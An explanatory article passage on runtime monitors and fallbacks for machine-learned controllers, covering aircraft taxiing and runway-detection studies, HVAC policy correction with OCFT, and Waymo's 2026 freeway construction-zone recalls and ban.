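The main test simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway. Sinha and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then ran the aircraft at other times of day and in rain and snow. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The share of missed failures stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting. False alarms (stops in runs where the network never exceeded its error tolerance) were close to zero for limits as low as 5%.

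With the limit at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in a stop would otherwise have ended in failure. In the rest, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway, since an error can exceed the tolerance without causing an accident.

The guarantee applies to conditions like those in the calibration runs. The 900 test runs had the same mix of weather as the first 100, so they show only that a small number of trials can prepare a system for a change that was foreseen. If the conditions differ, the bound grows by the total variation distance between the two distributions at the moment of failure, which nobody can calculate in advance.

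The method also assumes that only perception fails. The developer must know how the machine responds to its controls, to within a bounded disturbance, and a new heat source violates that assumption. Suppose the fallback in the heating example is full power, and the room must reach 19.5 °C by seven when it is 0 °C outside. With the heat pump, the room must be at least 18.2 °C at four and 19.1 °C at six. If the controller still calculates with the boiler's output, it will accept 16.2 °C at six and choose a fallback plan that leaves the room below 19.5 °C at seven.

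An engineer could plan for the weakest heat source the controller is likely to be used with. A limit based on 6 kW is safe in both houses down to about −10 °C, but it keeps the house with the boiler warmer at night than necessary.

Fallback-safe MPC also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. That is acceptable for an aircraft that has stopped on a runway, but a heating controller with a 5% false alarm rate would permanently stop using its learned rule after an average of five hours.

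### Correcting a policy from 14 days of data

Another option is to keep the old policy and change only the actions that would cause trouble. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Comfort-Constrained HVAC Control via Feature Transfer*, do this for a policy from another building, without needing to know how the policy works. Their method, OCFT, predicts the next temperature s′ from the current temperature s, other measurements z and the action a:

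s′ = θᵀ Φ(s, z, a) + d, |d| ≤ W

Φ is a set of features learned in the old building, θ contains coefficients for the new one, and d is a disturbance no larger than W. The new building's default controller first runs for 14 days. OCFT then keeps every θ that fits all the logged temperatures to within W. Each later reading can rule out more values, and OCFT always uses one that remains.

Whenever the old policy outputs an action, OCFT searches for the closest action that keeps the predicted temperature within the comfort limits, with a margin for disturbances. If no action can do that, it allows a violation but penalizes its size. The developer sets the balance between following the policy, which saves energy, and avoiding discomfort.

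The 14 days of data can reveal a new heat source, but only if the heating runs during that time. Suppose W is 0.2 °C and the only unknown coefficient is the heating system's output. In the box model, a single 15-minute step at full heat in the heat-pump house narrows that output to between 2 and 10 kW, which rules out the old boiler.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested OCFT in simulation with 870 policies trained in a five-zone building in one American climate. They moved the policies to a 15-zone office in 19 climates and ran them in January and July. The policies controlled only the dampers that regulate each zone's air supply. OCFT had 81% fewer comfort violations than the most energy-efficient alternative and used 11% more energy. It had 59% fewer violations than the alternative with the fewest violations and used 8% more energy.

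The number of violations is also provably finite, even with the worst disturbances that the bound allows. It can still be large, though, and a reduction of 81% leaves about a fifth of the violations. The theory also requires that one fixed θ describes the building. If an installer replaced the boiler after the first two weeks, the old readings would imply an output of 16 to 24 kW and the new ones 2 to 10 kW, so no value would fit both. The system could treat this contradiction as an alarm, discard the old readings and restart with the default controller.

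The table compares what the three methods assume about their fallback.

| Method | Fallback | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours with retraining | A separate robust controller | It works from whatever state the learned controller has left the building in |
| Fallback-safe MPC | A plan that leads to a recovery set | The plant is known, disturbances are bounded and the simpler sensors stay accurate |
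| OCFT | The default controller for 14 days, then the corrected policy itself | The default controller works, and the building does not change afterwards |

Fallback-safe MPC is the only method that checks at every step that it can still reach its fallback, and this check is only as reliable as its model of the system it controls.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues compared different triggers for a fallback in their study of runway detection. They tested three monitors, alone and together:

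- The ODD monitor rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the specified approach cone.
- The novelty monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects it if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-error monitor rejects an image if the network's internal features differ from those it had when it detected runways correctly in training.

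The first test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table's first three columns of figures give shares of all images. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
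|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and novelty | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model error | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Novelty and model error | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement one another, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. However, the three monitors together rejected about 41% of the images, and the error rate on the rest was still 17.7%. If each monitor had rejected the same share of images at random, together they would have caught errors on 8.6% of all images, compared with the actual 9.7%. Most of the benefit in this test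 therefore came from rejecting many images, and only the model-error monitor was clearly better than chance at choosing which ones to reject.

This is a harsh standard for the ODD monitor, because a correct result outside the approach cone is still one that nobody validated.

The novelty monitor did much better when the researchers damaged the images. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The novelty monitor caught all of these errors, while the model-error monitor caught only about one in 17. Both monitors did poorly on medium frosted-glass blur. The network was wrong on 38.6% of the blurred images, and neither monitor caught the error on 27.5% of the blurred images.

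The novelty monitor also rejected many images that the network could handle. In medium fog, the network's error rate rose only to 26.1%, but the monitor rejected correct results on 58.7% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such conditions are rare, but this argument would be weaker at an airport with frequent fog. They also acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct results overall for a safety-critical system.

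These tests counted each image separately. A real landing approach produces a sequence of images, so a system could wait for several rejections before acting, though errors on neighbouring images are probably correlated. The system would also need a fallback, such as handing over to the pilot or abandoning the landing, and the study did not test one.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped offering freeway rides after its cars had repeatedly driven into lanes closed for construction. Similar incidents had led to a recall in June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in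 the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

These causes call for different corrections. A car that does not recognise a construction zone needs better detection, whereas one that recognises it but gives priority to another hazard needs a better response. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a response problem on flooded roads, where a car on a faster road might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps as an interim remedy.

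Waymo restricted freeway driving because of the construction zones. It began updating its software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority, and made a car slow down if it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone.

The incidents continued after these changes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes three cars entering an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates these events to 5 and 6 November.

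Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo then narrowed its operating conditions to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures, but three more cars entered closed lanes three days later, on 9 November, bringing the total since 1 October to 11. Such a restriction depends on knowing where the closures are. Infobae notes that a sudden change can make a road differ from the cars' detailed maps, and that help from remote staff is not always enough at freeway speeds.

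On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets the same day, but continued freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. The company filed a new recall on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

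Waymo described the circumstances behind the new recall only as unusual, so the autumn incidents may have had different causes from those in April and May. The report on the spring incidents does not mention training data, so the closures may have been familiar inputs that the software handled badly. In that case, even a perfect novelty detector would not have helped.

The ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. CBS News reports that the agency wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. A period without incidents during the ban would not be enough, because cars that stay off the freeway cannot enter its closed lanes.
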